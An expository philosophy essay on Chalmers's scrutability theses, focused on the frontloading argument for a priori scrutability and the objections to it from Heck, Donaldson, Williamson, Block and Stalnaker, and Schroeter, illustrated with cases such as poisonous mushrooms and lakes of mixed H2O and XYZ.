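Some people seem able to recognise things without being able to explain how. The standard example in philosophy is the chicken sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex but, as philosophers tell the story, cannot say what the difference looks like. The sexer may even be responding to a cue that does not affect conscious experience. If so, the sexer's knowledge that a chick is male may not rest on core evidence.

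This would be a counterexample to the Core Evidence thesis, but Chalmers argues that anything people can know by using a recognitional skill like this, they could also know without it. A farmer can wait a few months to see which chicks grow into cocks, and a biologist can examine a chick's internal organs. Both methods use core evidence, so the case doesn't refute the Core Knowability thesis. P contains the same information, since it describes each chick's organs and later development.

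The reasoner could also use P to predict how the sexer would sort a particular chick. The prediction would be evidence of the chick's sex only if the sexer were reliable, and the reasoner could check this against what earlier chicks grew into.

Recognising an astronaut by the spacesuit is different, because it relies on a belief about who is wearing which suit, even when it is immediate. Astronauts' faces are hard to see behind their visors, so from Apollo 13 onwards NASA put red stripes on the commander's suit. Someone who had watched for long enough might look at a figure on the Moon and see at once that it was Alan Shepard, without thinking about stripes. But if the astronauts had swapped suits, the viewer would have mistaken the other man for Shepard just as quickly.

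The skill isn't needed here, because one can check the hidden belief itself. P describes both the stripes and the path of the body inside the suit, back through the launch to Shepard's childhood. The viewer judges quickly, from less evidence than PQI contains.

Chalmers calls his case for dispensability only *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless somebody finds a good reason against it. To refute it, a critic would need a truth that people can know only by recognition. Such an example is hard to construct, because if there were no other way to tell which verdicts were correct, it would be difficult to show that recognition gave people knowledge.

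The most promising candidates are qualities that seem to depend on people's reactions, such as whether a face looks friendly. Even if no measurement matches people's verdicts about faces except the verdicts themselves, PQI includes the reactions on which the quality depends, because Q describes how people experience the face and the regularities in Q help to show how others would experience it. Such a quality would be a problem only if no reaction anyone could have would settle whether a face had it, and then people could not recognize it either.

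### Truths that nobody can find out

Premise 3 is that ordinary truths are unknowable only if they are remote or Fitchian. A remote truth is out of the subject's reach because of where or when the subject is. Suppose a pebble in a distant galaxy weighs exactly 40 grams. Ann will never find this out, though someone standing next to the pebble could weigh it. P gives the pebble's mass, so Ann can easily work out what it weighs if PQI is true.

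A Fitchian example is a frost crystal on the pebble that lasts until noon but would melt if anyone came close enough to see it. Nobody could discover by going to look that it lasts until noon. Ann can still suppose that PQI is true, and P describes the crystal at every moment until noon. Her supposing this does not affect the crystal, so the conclusion of the argument is about conditional scrutability.

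The distant pebble raises a worry about counterfactuals. If nobody ever visits it, nobody ever has evidence about it, so PQI records none. P gives the pebble's mass and shape directly. To find its colour, the reasoner has to work out what a visitor *would* have observed, using the laws in P and the regularities in Q, as with the closed fridge.

PQI may not settle some counterfactuals. Suppose that nobody tossed a certain coin, and that the laws of nature leave the result of a toss to chance. Some philosophers hold that either "It would have landed heads" or "It would have landed tails" is true, even though nothing else in the world settles which. Chalmers could reply that neither is determinately true, or he could include the true one among P's truths about counterfactual dependence. The example of the visitor to the pebble does not raise this problem, because it does not matter exactly which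 photons would have reached the visitor's eyes.

Premise 3 faces a more direct challenge from the *epistemic* theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defends. According to this theory, a pond becomes a lake at an exact but unknowable size. "This is a lake" could be true of a borderline case just above that size. Nobody could know that it was true, even though the lake is not remote and investigating it would not change its size. PQI would give the lake's exact size without revealing the size at which a pond becomes a lake.

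Chalmers can answer that the thesis covers only determinate truths, and that this is not one of them. A defender of the epistemic theory will object that he has saved the premise by leaving out a truth that nobody can know. Those who think that borderline cases have no hidden answers will not be troubled by this objection. The example does show that premise 3 is more than an observation about distance and disturbance, because it also assumes that nothing else about the everyday world is hidden from an investigator in the right place.

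### Certainty and ordinary knowledge

If the argument from elimination succeeds, it delivers certainty, because no hypothesis remains on which *M* is false. It therefore fails if even one such hypothesis survives with a credence of one in a million. This is why caloric fluid and particles that never compose a tree matter, although neither would make a sensible person doubt that tea is hot or that there are trees.

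The argument from knowability requires only that a truth be knowable, not that the evidence exclude every alternative. Ann knows that there is water in her glass even though her evidence has not excluded every possible trick. If she can know this despite those possibilities, she can also know despite them that if PQI is true, there is water in the glass. The argument can also cover truths for which nobody could list all the alternatives, such as that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. If the evidence would allow a geologist to know this, no one has to prove that every rival explanation is impossible.

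The difference becomes important when a reasoner combines many conclusions. Suppose someone works out 100 independent truths from PQI, with a credence of 0.99 in each. Their credence that all of them are true is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A person who works out each truth to an ordinary standard may therefore have to expect a mistake somewhere in the complete picture. If they were certain of each of the 100 truths, they would be certain of all of them together. Chalmers needs this stronger result for his theory of meaning.

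## The frontloading argument for a priori scrutability

Ann can suppose that PQI is true and work out from her armchair that there would then be water in her glass. This does not make her conclusion a priori, because she may be relying on what she has learned from experience, as a retired detective does when he solves a case from his armchair by drawing on earlier ones. Chalmers (2010), in *Constructing the World Lecture 3*, therefore asks whether people's justification for conclusions like Ann's is still essentially empirical. Conditional scrutability is compatible with either answer, because it allows Ann to use anything she knows.

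Chalmers has two main arguments that Ann needs no evidence from experience, and he stated each in about a line in his earlier slides on concepts. The first is that a speaker who suspends all empirical beliefs can still know the conditional. The second is that any empirical knowledge the speaker turns out to need can be added to the base.

### Suspending every empirical belief

Suppose that before Ann thinks about PQI, she stops believing everything she has learned from experience. She no longer takes it for granted that rivers run downhill or that she has ever drunk a glass of water. For any ordinary truth *M*, Chalmers argues:

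1. Ann would still have justification for believing *M* on the supposition of PQI.
2. So this justification does not come from experience.
3. So she has a priori justification for "If PQI, then *M*".

Chalmers supports the first line by returning to the Cosmoscope. Its users can look up whatever empirical information they need, so they do not have to bring any with them. The step to the second line depends on how experience supports beliefs. When Ann smells gas, the smell justifies her belief that there is a smell of gas, and her further conclusions rest on that belief. If experience always supports conclusions through beliefs like this one, someone who has suspended all such beliefs is no longer using experience as evidence.

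However, people are poor judges of which of their beliefs come from experience. Ann assumes that objects go on existing when nobody is looking at them. She may have learned this as an infant or been born assuming it, and she can hardly suspend a belief she has never noticed. Chalmers concedes the point and claims only that no *obviously* empirical belief seems to support the conditional. According to Heck, the book devotes less than two pages to this argument, which Chalmers himself calls "somewhat flat-footed". Heck adds that the argument requires judgements about what an ideal reasoner could know in a state of Cartesian doubt, and that the two sides disagree about what counts as an empirical belief.

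Suspending beliefs may also leave habits of inference in place. A gardener who has seen hundreds of wilting plants may infer "It needs water" directly from drooping leaves, without any belief about plants in general. If experience both trained this habit and justifies it, the gardener could suspend every empirical belief and still rely on experience.

### Moving the evidence into the antecedent

In the frontloading argument, Ann adds her evidence to what she is supposing, so she does not have to set aside everything she believes. The argument depends on the *frontloading principle*: if someone knows *M* with justification from evidence *E*, they can know "If *E*, then *M*" with justification independent of *E*.

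Suppose that a mushroom is growing by Ann's fence, and let *M* be "That mushroom is poisonous." PQI describes every molecule in the mushroom, but Ann does not work through the chemistry. Years ago, her dog ate a death cap and died three days later. Let *E* be "The dog ate a death cap and died." When Ann supposes PQI, she finds that the mushroom by the fence is of the same kind, remembers the dog, and concludes *M*. The argument then has five steps:

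1. Ann knows that if PQI, then *M*, with justification from *E*.
2. By the frontloading principle, she can know that if PQI and *E*, then *M*, with justification independent of *E*. She no longer relies on her memory, because the dog's death is now part of what she supposes.
3. If *E* was the only evidence from experience she was using, this longer conditional is a priori.
4. "If PQI, then *E*" is also a priori. P describes the dog's body, the mushroom going down its throat and its liver failing over the next three days, and I lets Ann identify the dog as hers.
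5. So *E* adds nothing to PQI, and "If PQI, then *M*" is a priori.

With □ for "it is a priori that", the last three steps are

$$\frac{\Box\big((PQI \wedge E) \rightarrow M\big) \qquad \Box(PQI \rightarrow E)}{\Box(PQI \rightarrow M)}$$

The inference is valid, so a critic has to object to one of the premises. The frontloading principle supports the left premise, and the right premise depends on what *E* is about.

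The conclusion can be no more certain than the evidence makes it. A single death is weak evidence of poison, since the dog might have been ill already. If Ann's evidence makes *M* only 90 percent likely, frontloading gives her a conditional she can be 90 percent confident in. PQI contains better evidence than Ann's memory, because P describes the toxins in the mushroom and how they stop liver cells from making proteins. But the certainty that Chalmers wants for his theory of meaning has to come from the description or from the argument from elimination, not from frontloading itself.

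### Supposing instead of believing

Chalmers defends the principle with reasoning that Ann could carry out. She suspends judgement about whether the dog died, supposes that it did, and concludes on that supposition that the mushroom is poisonous. She then drops the supposition and is left with the conditional "If the dog died, the mushroom is poisonous." She had no opinion about whether the dog died while she was reasoning, so a belief that it died cannot have been part of her justification.

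The Bayesian theory of belief provides a second defence. Let cr₁ be Ann's credences before she learns *E*, and cr₂ her credences afterwards. If *E* is all the relevant evidence she has gained, the standard rule for learning is

$$cr_2(M) = cr_1(M \mid E)$$

So if the dog's death leaves Ann 90 percent confident that mushrooms of this kind are poisonous, she must already have been 90 percent confident of this on the supposition that a dog would eat one and die. *E* cannot have justified her earlier conditional confidence, because it was not yet part of her evidence. In the lecture, Chalmers calls this backwards use of the rule *reconditionalization*.

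Chalmers applies the backwards rule only where the earlier conditional credence exists. Mary, for example, may have no credence at all about "this experience of red" before she leaves her black-and-white room, because she lacks the concept. Chalmers also needs a version that concerns a single time, on which Ann, who now knows *E*, has justification independent of *E* for the conditional. He says the rule about earlier credences "strongly suggests" this version, but the rule does not entail it, because it covers only how confident Ann should be, not what justifies her confidence. This matters most when *E* is everything Ann has ever experienced, because the earlier time would then be before her first experience, when she presumably had no credences about mushrooms.

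*E* must also include all the evidence that Ann uses. In the fallen leaves example, learning that an even number fell lets her infer that somebody knows this, but merely supposing that an even number fell does not. This fits the principle, because her inference also relied on her having learned that the number was even. Once *E* includes this, frontloading gives her the harmless conditional that if an even number fell and she has learned this, then somebody knows it.

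### A priori truths about an opera house

In his 2014 review of *Constructing the World*, Tom Donaldson uses an example to show how much follows from the frontloading principle alone. A man called Aurel has never been to Australia but knows from maps, pictures and other people that there is an opera house in Sydney. Let *E*₀ be a huge sentence that expresses all of Aurel's empirical evidence. The principle implies that Aurel can know "If *E*₀, then there is an opera house in Sydney" with justification independent of *E*₀. Since he has no other empirical evidence, he can know this conditional a priori.

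The conditional does not seem to be *analytic*, that is, true purely because of what its words mean. Aurel might be the victim of an elaborate practical joke, and nothing in the meaning of "opera house" rules this out. So if the principle is right, some a priori truths are not analytic, which many empiricists deny. Chalmers accepts this consequence. He builds on Carnap's work but thinks reason can establish more than Carnap allowed.

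An empiricist might reply that Aurel cannot rule out the joke by reasoning, so his conditional is at best very probable. *Varieties of Apriority* allows for this reply, holding that a conditional from someone's total evidence to a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence may have some a priori justification but is not *conclusively* a priori. The conditional from PQI to the opera house avoids the objection, because P describes the building itself and so rules out the joke.

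Donaldson finds the defence of the principle powerful but sees three ways to resist it. Some methods of reasoning may produce knowledge when a person believes the premises but not when they only suppose them. Aurel may also be unable to suspend judgement about *E*₀, because it contains all his evidence. Finally, some non-standard theories of rational credence, such as one of Brian Weatherson's, may not support the principle.

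Aurel's difficulty seems the least serious of the three. No human could suspend judgement about a lifetime of evidence, but the scrutability theses already idealize well beyond human limits. An ideal reasoner who had Aurel's concepts without his memories would have no such evidence to suspend judgement about. The first objection is more promising, but a critic would have to find a form of reasoning that applies only to beliefs and that PQI cannot make unnecessary.

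The journal *Analysis* published a debate about the book in 2014. Neta (2014), in *Chalmers's Frontloading Argument for A Priori Scrutability*, criticised the argument, and Heck cites him and Laura Schroeter for worries about the frontloading step. Schroeter questions whether people can apply a concept to a described case without relying on experience. Stanley, in *Constructing Meanings*, instead criticised Chalmers's theory of meaning, which Chalmers presents as a version of Gottlob Frege's. Stanley argues that the theory does not explain why some true statements are informative and others trivial. Chalmers (2014), in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense*, replied to all three critics.

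### Keeping the evidence inside the base

Even if the frontloading principle is true, applying it may require adding truths to the base. Suppose Ann's evidence for the conditional about the mushroom were "Death caps are poisonous." Frontloading this evidence would yield the conditional "If PQI and death caps are poisonous, then that mushroom is poisonous." This may well be a priori, but it would not show that truths about poison follow from physics and experience.

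The same problem is sharper for moral truths. Chalmers excludes these from the ordinary truths, but as Heck notes, he later uses the same argument to extend a priori scrutability to them. Suppose Ann judges that if PQI, then a certain man acted wrongly, and her reason is that it is wrong to hurt animals for fun. Frontloading moves this principle into the antecedent. An opponent who thinks that moral truths never follow from non-moral ones can consistently accept the new conditional, because its antecedent already contains a moral truth. In another review of the book, Brian Garrett (2013) likewise points out that a moral realist could think people know moral truths from other moral truths, and not from anything like PQTI alone.

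Chalmers would be content if the evidence people needed came in only a few kinds, because the base could then grow and still be compact. The thesis would fail if the evidence were open-ended, with separate and unavoidable facts about water, kangaroos, trees and so on. To exclude this, he uses the Core Knowability thesis, on which evidence about experience and perceptible qualities is enough for any knowable ordinary truth that is not Fitchian. Let *C* be evidence of this kind. If Ann can know "If PQI, then *M*" on the basis of *C*, the argument becomes

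$$\frac{\Box\big((PQI \wedge C) \rightarrow M\big) \qquad \Box(PQI \rightarrow C)}{\Box(PQI \rightarrow M)}$$

For the mushroom, *C* might include a brown, four-legged shape swallowing a pale object and later lying still. The colours, tastes and smells in *C* are not in the base, so the argument works only if they follow from PQI a priori. Heck points out that Chalmers cannot use frontloading to show this, because the frontloading argument already assumes it. Chalmers therefore needs a separate argument about these qualities. If that argument fails, he is willing to add them to the base, which would still be compact.

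### Causing, mediating and justifying

Ann's conclusions depend on her past experience in many ways, not all of which make them empirical. If she had never seen or heard of a mushroom, she might not have the concept. Chalmers calls the role of experience in supplying a concept *enabling*. A sudden fear of poison might also have prompted her to think about the question. These are *causal* roles, and experience plays a causal role in mathematics too. A child may learn to count with apples, but the apples are not evidence that 2 + 3 = 5.

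A fact about experience can also be a *mediating* step in someone's reasoning. Ann may work out from PQI that the dog died, and from this that the mushroom is poisonous. The dog's death is then like a lemma in a proof, which is itself derived from the axioms.

The conditional would be empirical only if the dog's death played a *justifying* role. Ann would then take that fact from her own memory and use it to support a conclusion that PQI and reasoning did not support by themselves. Frontloading is supposed to show that a fact with a justifying role can always have a mediating role instead.

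Chalmers also has a test for telling these roles apart. Let PQI* be a description on which the dog ate the mushroom and was fine because it contained no toxins. Ann can work out from PQI* that the mushroom is harmless. She does not use the dog's death, since the dog did not die on this description. The dog's death therefore seems to matter only when the description implies it, which suggests that it plays a mediating role.

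Ann's early experience of mushrooms is different, because it helps her just as much when she supposes a description of the world on which she has never seen one. On that supposition, the claim that she has seen mushrooms is false and cannot justify her conclusion, so the role of this experience must be enabling.

Chalmers applies the test to Block and Stalnaker's claim that people can work out what water is only because they know from experience that the world is simple. Suppose that, in a description like PQI, the lakes contain five unrelated liquids that look and taste alike. Ann could still work out something about water from it, perhaps that there are five sorts of water. Her belief that the real world is simple would not support this conclusion. So if simplicity matters in the ordinary case, it is probably because PQI describes a simple world.

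The test is less useful when the description does not show whether the world is simple. In deRosset's example, a reasoner assumes that there is no caloric fluid, but does not derive this from PQI. Applying the test would require a description that settled the matter, and deRosset doubts that even PQTI does.

### Williamson on inches and ants

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson doubts that there is an important distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge. One of his examples is the claim that any two marks nine inches apart would have at least nineteen centimetres between them. The claim is true, since nine inches is nearly 23 centimetres. Someone who does not know how to convert inches into centimetres might still come to know it by picturing the two marks and judging the distance by eye.

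Williamson argues that past experience does more here than provide the concepts of an inch and a centimetre, because it has trained the person's eye. But this experience does not seem to be evidence, since the person need not remember any past measurements or use them as premises. He concludes that the knowledge does not fit naturally into either the a priori or the a posteriori category.

Chalmers replies that whether the knowledge is a priori depends on how the person thinks of a centimetre. If they think of it as whatever length people around them call "a centimetre", they are relying on evidence about those people, and their knowledge is empirical. If they think of it directly as a certain visual length, experience may have given them the concept without justifying the judgement.

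Williamson also uses the example that two marks nine inches apart would be farther apart than an ant's front and back legs. Chalmers counts this claim as empirical because having seen ants entitles someone to their mental picture of one. Williamson worries that if we count trained skills as evidence here, we may also have to count them in standard cases of a priori knowledge, such as "Whoever knows something believes it." Chalmers sees no reason to think that experience supports this judgement in the way that seeing ants supports the judgement about the marks.

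Chalmers seems right about the ants, but his reply depends on distinguishing past experience that justifies a skill from past experience that merely caused it, and nobody has a general method for doing this. This matters for frontloading because Ann can move a sentence into the antecedent of a conditional, but she can't move a learned perceptual skill there.

Pruss (2014), in *The a priori and the a posteriori*, raises another doubt about the distinction. He imagines that people evolved to believe both that the number one has a successor and that many snakes are dangerous, because each belief was true and helped them survive. The two beliefs then seem to have the same status. If the innate belief about snakes counts as a priori because no individual learned it from experience, many other truths could be a priori too. They would then be a priori scrutable from any base, and the thesis would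 be trivial.

Chalmers discusses similar cases of innate knowledge about the world. His best reply is that evolution might make a belief reliable but could not make it certain, so an innate belief about snakes could not be conclusively a priori, although a truth of arithmetic could. This reply protects the conclusive version of the thesis, but frontloading alone does not establish that version when the evidence is inconclusive.

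### Heck's charge of redundancy

Heck accepts the frontloading principle for the sake of argument but objects to how Chalmers keeps the evidence inside the base. Chalmers told Heck privately that Heck had understood the argument correctly.

Suppose Ann's background knowledge *E* is again that the dog ate a death cap and died. The Core Knowability thesis implies that she could know *E* from core evidence *C*, such as that a brown shape swallowed something and later lay still. But she might also need to know what dogs look like and that an animal lying cold and still is probably dead. If she knows these things only from experience, "If *C*, then *E*" is not a priori. In that case, she cannot replace *E* with *C* in an a priori argument, and some empirical evidence remains outside the base.

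To close the gap, Chalmers needs the stronger thesis that every knowable truth is knowable from core evidence *without any background knowledge*. His own version of the argument applies Core Knowability directly to "If PQI, then *M*" instead of to *E*, but it too requires *C* to be all the relevant empirical evidence.

According to Heck, the stronger thesis makes frontloading unnecessary. The argument from knowability would then lead straight to the a priori version:

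1. Every knowable truth is knowable from core evidence without background knowledge.
2. So someone who knew the facts that core evidence reveals, such as shapes, colours and experiences, could work out every knowable truth without background knowledge.
3. So they could know in advance, still without background knowledge, that if those facts hold, the truth holds.
4. Those facts follow a priori from PQI.
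5. So every knowable truth is a priori scrutable from PQI.

None of these steps requires the frontloading principle. Heck also sees no reason why Chalmers's way of extending conditional scrutability to unknowable truths would not work for a priori scrutability.

A redundant argument can still be sound, so Heck's more damaging point is that nobody who doubts a priori scrutability will accept the stronger thesis. In one way, the thesis is harder to believe than the conclusion. PQI includes the chemical composition of everything in the lakes, whereas core evidence includes only what people can perceive or introspect. Chemists learned what water is by looking at instruments, but they knew a great deal about those instruments. A reasoner who had only the colours and shapes on the dials would have much more to work out than one who had PQI.

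Heck also doubts that facts about human knowledge can support a claim about ideal reasoners. Core Knowability may be plausible because human knowledge seems to rest on perception and introspection. But no human can understand all of PQI, so it is unclear why the thesis should apply to knowledge of "If PQI, then *M*".

### Inferences that rest on facts

Chalmers would find it difficult to avoid the stronger thesis by making all of Ann's background knowledge explicit. When the gardener goes straight from drooping leaves to "It needs water", for example, the inference works because plants in fact droop when they are dry, whether or not the gardener has a belief about plants in general.

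People may make many inferences like this, some of them innate. Heck cites research by Susan Gelman and others suggesting that small children expect the world to contain natural kinds, such as species and substances, long before they have enough evidence for this. So Ann may assume, without having learned it, that mushrooms that look alike are alike inside. Her method would give her knowledge only because the world happens to be orderly. Block and Stalnaker's objection would then be that people's knowledge depends on the world being simple, not on their knowing that it is.

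Chalmers replies that a reasoner can always replace such an inference with a similar one that has an explicit premise. Ann can reason from how the mushroom looks and from *S*, the claim that mushrooms that look alike are alike inside. Frontloading then lets her move *S* into the antecedent. Heck accepts this step, but *S* is now outside the base. To show that *S* follows from PQI, Chalmers refers back to his original arguments, chiefly frontloading. But frontloading requires the stronger form of Core Knowability, which already excludes inferences that depend on facts like *S*. Heck concludes that the reply is circular.

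### Frontloading again and again

Ann could also repeat the process. If *S* depends on further background knowledge, she could look for core evidence for that knowledge, move whatever it depends on into the antecedent too, and continue until nothing empirical is left. Heck argues that the process might never finish, even if Ann has limited background knowledge, because two pieces of it may depend on each other.

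Suppose botanists have tested many mushrooms, and consider four sentences:

- *C*₀: the tested mushrooms that looked alike had the same effects.
- *C*₁: the tested mushrooms look just like the untested ones.
- *E*₀: mushrooms that look alike are alike inside.
- *E*₁: the tested mushrooms are typical.

The test results *C*₀ support *E*₀, but only if the tested mushrooms are typical. The appearances *C*₁ support *E*₁, but only if looks are a guide to what is inside. Frontloading therefore gives two conditionals:

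$$(C_0 \wedge E_1) \rightarrow E_0 \qquad\qquad (C_1 \wedge E_0) \rightarrow E_1$$

Suppose that *C*₀ and *C*₁ are true but *E*₀ and *E*₁ are false, because the botanists happened to test an unrepresentative batch. Both material conditionals are still true, since each has a false antecedent. So neither *E*₀ nor *E*₁ follows from the core evidence and the two conditionals.

A loop like this would be unacceptable if Ann's only reason for each belief were the other belief. But Core Knowability concerns only how someone *could* know a truth, and Ann may in fact know *E*₀ and *E*₁ in some other way. The thesis therefore allows such a loop, so Chalmers cannot use it to show that the process ends.

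Combining all the background facts into one large sentence *S* does not help. If core evidence supports *S* only through inferences that depend on *S* itself, frontloading gives

$$(C \wedge S) \rightarrow S$$

This is a priori but useless. For example, some philosophers think experience gives people knowledge of an external world, but only through inferences that are reliable because there is such a world. Frontloading would then give Ann only the conditional that if she has these experiences and there is an external world, then there is an external world.

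In that example, PQI helps where core evidence alone does not. P describes the external world, so a reasoner who supposes PQI can get *S* directly from the base. Whether this works in other cases depends on *S*. For the mushrooms, P describes the inside of every mushroom that ever grows, so the reasoner can tell whether mushrooms that look alike are also alike inside. For temperature, *S* would be the claim that heat has no hidden intermediate cause, and it is not clear that the base implies this.

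Heck suggests that Chalmers should argue for a priori scrutability case by case, as he already does for the conditional scrutability of moral and social truths. The argument from elimination is well suited to this, and Heck considers it by far the strongest of Chalmers's arguments for conditional scrutability. If a reasoner can use PQI and a priori reasoning alone to rule out every hypothesis on which *M* is false, then *M* is a priori scrutable, and the reasoner has no background evidence to frontload.

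## Whether applying a concept to a described case needs experience

Frontloading lets Ann move her evidence into the antecedent of a conditional, but she must still apply words to what she supposes. If the word "water" never appears in a description of the lakes, she has to judge whether the lakes contain water. The a priori version of scrutability requires that competent speakers could make such judgements about a fully described case without relying on anything they learned from experience. This is hardest to believe when the case is unlike anything they have met.

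### The mixed lakes

Suppose chemists test the liquid in the world's lakes, rivers and taps and find that it is half H₂O and half XYZ, thoroughly mixed. Either compound alone would look, taste and behave just like the mixture. A few mountain springs contain pure H₂O. Let MIX be a complete description of this world that contains the same kinds of information as PQTI but doesn't use the word "water". Ann supposes that MIX is true of her own world, and that she has one glass from the tap and another from a spring.

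She can find precedents for at least three verdicts. Air turned out to be a mixture of gases, and people went on calling the mixture "air". Jade turned out to be two minerals, and people now say there are two sorts of jade. A 12-carat gold ring is half other metals, and a jeweller would say only half of it is gold.

| If Ann follows the precedent of | "water" refers to | the tap glass holds | the spring glass holds |
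|---|---|---|---|
| air | the mixture | water | one ingredient of water |
| jade | H₂O and XYZ | two sorts of water | one sort of water |
| gold | H₂O | water and XYZ in equal parts | only water |

The verdict based on gold may appeal for the wrong reason. Following Kripke, many philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H₂O. On this view, if the lakes *had been* half XYZ, they would have been only half water. But Ann is asking what water is if the lakes *are* half XYZ, and she can't answer that from what she knows about the lakes of our world.

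Chalmers and Jackson find a similar confusion in an argument by Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker about boiling. On Twin Earth, people use "boiling" for a process in XYZ that only looks like the boiling of H₂O. They could truly say that if H₂O existed and behaved as it does in our kettles, it would not be boiling. Block and Stalnaker take this to show that nobody could deduce from physics that H₂O boils. Chalmers and Jackson reply that the Twin Earth sentence is about a world its speakers regard as merely possible, so it is relevant to what is necessary. Whether a conditional is a priori depends instead on what a speaker should conclude if the description is true of the actual world.

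### What the methods of science contribute

Block and Stalnaker have another argument that does not depend on this confusion. They accept that "water" is a word for a natural kind, but think speakers can give up this assumption if the lakes turn out to contain no single kind. Knowing the language is not always enough to decide what to say in such cases. People would have to rely on simplicity, on changing their existing beliefs as little as possible, and on other general principles of scientific method.

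In the case of MIX, these principles seem to favour the precedent of air. If we follow it, "The lake is full of water" stays true and "water" keeps a single referent. Ann could work this out from her armchair, but Block and Stalnaker hold that her verdict would still not be a priori, because she would be using theories and principles that people have "absorbed through our scientific culture". A speaker in 1700, before chemists had separated air into different gases, would not have had this precedent and might reasonably have given a different answer.

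Chalmers and Jackson agree that scientists use simplicity to find out what the world contains. For example, the evidence about heat fits both the hypothesis that there is only molecular motion and the hypothesis that there is also ghost heat, and scientists reject ghost heat because the first hypothesis is simpler. But someone who supposes a complete description does not need to choose between such hypotheses. MIX specifies what is in every lake, so Ann does not need simplicity to work that out.

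Ann still has to decide what to call it. Chalmers and Jackson reply that Block and Stalnaker have given no argument against the simple alternative that speakers already tacitly grasp how "water" applies in such cases, just as they tacitly grasp how "knowledge" applies in Gettier's. If simplicity affects Ann's verdict, this may be because she has acquired a concept whose conditions of application involve simplicity. Her scientific education would then explain how she acquired the concept, but it would not be evidence for her verdict.

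The test from the frontloading argument supports part of this reply. If MIX makes one of Ann's beliefs about liquids false, that belief can hardly justify her verdict. But she may also have learned a rule, such as "When a familiar stuff turns out to be a mixture, keep the old name for the mixture." Such a rule is neither true nor false, so MIX cannot make it false, and she cannot move it into the antecedent as she could a piece of evidence. If experience is what entitles her to follow the rule, her verdict is still empirical.

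The difficulty of stating the rule does not help Block and Stalnaker's argument. They suggest that an a priori entailment would require analyzing water as "the *unique* waterish stuff in our environment", which fails if there are two such stuffs. Chalmers and Jackson try analyzing it as "the dominant watery stuff in our environment, if there is one" and otherwise as any watery stuff. This doesn't settle Ann's case, because the mixture is dominant if it counts as one stuff, but neither compound is dominant if it counts as two. Chalmers and Jackson expect that any such formula would need further refinement.

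Block and Stalnaker also hold that identities, such as water being H₂O, have no explanations. On this view, scientists accept an identity because it makes the best sense of their evidence, not because they could deduce it. Chalmers and Jackson compare such identities to that of Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. Suppose someone grants that a man whose parents called him Samuel Clemens published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that people's present use of both names goes back to him. If they still deny that Clemens was Twain, there is no further fact for them to discover.

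This seems right about Twain, because the description leaves only one reasonable answer. MIX leaves no hidden fact about the lakes either, but a reasonable speaker might give any of three answers. So a complete description can answer every question about the liquid without making it obvious how to apply the word.

### Whether simplicity is an a priori guide

If preferring simple hypotheses is part of being rational, Ann can rely on simplicity and still reason a priori. There is a good argument that people cannot have learned this preference entirely from experience. Let *H*₁ be the hypothesis that every lake contains the mixture. Let *H*₂ be the hypothesis that every lake anyone has tested contains it, while all the others contain some third liquid. Both hypotheses predict the test results *E* so far. By the rules of probability,

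$$\frac{cr(H_1 \mid E)}{cr(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{cr(H_1)}{cr(H_2)} \times \frac{cr(E \mid H_1)}{cr(E \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is 1, because both hypotheses make the results certain. A chemist who prefers *H*₁ after the tests must therefore have preferred it to the same degree before them.

The chemist may have learned from earlier discoveries that simple hypotheses tend to succeed. But the record of those discoveries also fits the claim that simple hypotheses succeed only until today, and the chemist needs a preference for simplicity again to reject that claim. So either some preference of this kind is justified before any evidence, or people can be justified in following a habit merely because it is reliable. Philosophers who accept the second option don't need an a priori principle of simplicity.

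Even if the preference for simplicity is a priori, it may be too general to determine what Ann should call the liquid in her glass. Simplicity could mean giving "water" a single referent that fills the lakes, which favours the mixture, or choosing a referent with a simple chemical nature, which favours H₂O. To decide between these, Ann might need empirical knowledge of which kinds of classification have proved useful in chemistry.

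The two uses of simplicity also differ in how certain they can make her. If she uses it to choose between hypotheses, the more complicated one might still be true, so deRosset's caloric fluid remains a problem if the base does not exclude it. But when simplicity helps determine how a word applies, there is no hidden fact for her to be wrong about, and a verdict on MIX could be certain, provided her concept determines one.

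### When nobody has settled what to say

Chalmers and Jackson accept that many concepts are indeterminate, especially in scenarios far from what speakers have taken for granted. Block and Stalnaker's example is "rheumatism". As doctors learned more about the various diseases behind one central syndrome, people came to use the word for the syndrome rather than for the diseases. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that before this, the word may not have determinately referred to either the syndrome in general or the most common disease behind it. People could just as rationally have settled on the disease.

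On their account, such a decision slightly changes the concept. A sentence that was neither true nor false becomes true, and a conditional that was not a priori becomes a priori. At each stage, whatever the word determinately applies to still follows a priori from a full enough description. The change does not affect conclusions people drew earlier with the old concept, even if they must now word them differently.

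If "water" is indeterminate in this way, MIX is not a counterexample. Neither "The spring glass holds water" nor its negation would be determinately true in that scenario, and the thesis covers only determinate truths. This reply is reasonable in some cases. But a defender could use it to protect the thesis from any disagreement, so they need an independent reason to call the disputed sentence indeterminate.

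Chalmers and Jackson offer a test for whether a decision about how to apply a word refined its meaning. If people who knew the facts could rationally have decided either way, the word was indeterminate and their decision refined it. If reason required one decision, they could have reached it before anyone discovered the facts, by supposing that the facts held. The test works well for arbitrary choices of terminology, but not against Block and Stalnaker, who can accept that reason required one decision and would add that it did so only for people with a certain scientific education.

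### Answering "What is water?" as part of a community

Suppose chemists in one country test the springs first and teach for a century that water is H₂O. When they test the lakes, they say that the lakes are only half water. Chemists in another country test the lakes first and conclude that water is a mixture. Even after everyone learns everything about both liquids, the two countries still disagree about what water is.

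Cases like this matter to *semantic externalists*, who think that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, not only on what is in the speaker's mind. Laura Schroeter argues that the move from weaker to stronger versions of scrutability depends on a controversial view of how people ought to answer questions of the form "What is *x*?" An externalist has good reason to reject this view, because on the externalist picture someone who asks what water is may start from beliefs and practices they share with others, and revise them as a whole when new facts come in. They need not have begun with a fixed conditional that specified the right answer for every possible discovery.

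The two countries alone do not refute Chalmers. A complete description of each country would include its textbooks and the order of its discoveries, so an ideal reasoner could take that history into account. The reasoner could then arrive at two different a priori conditionals, each correct for the country it describes. The objection succeeds only if the right answer depends on the *reasoner's* commitments as well as on the described history. Two ideal reasoners who supposed the same description could then rationally disagree about whether the tap glass holds water.

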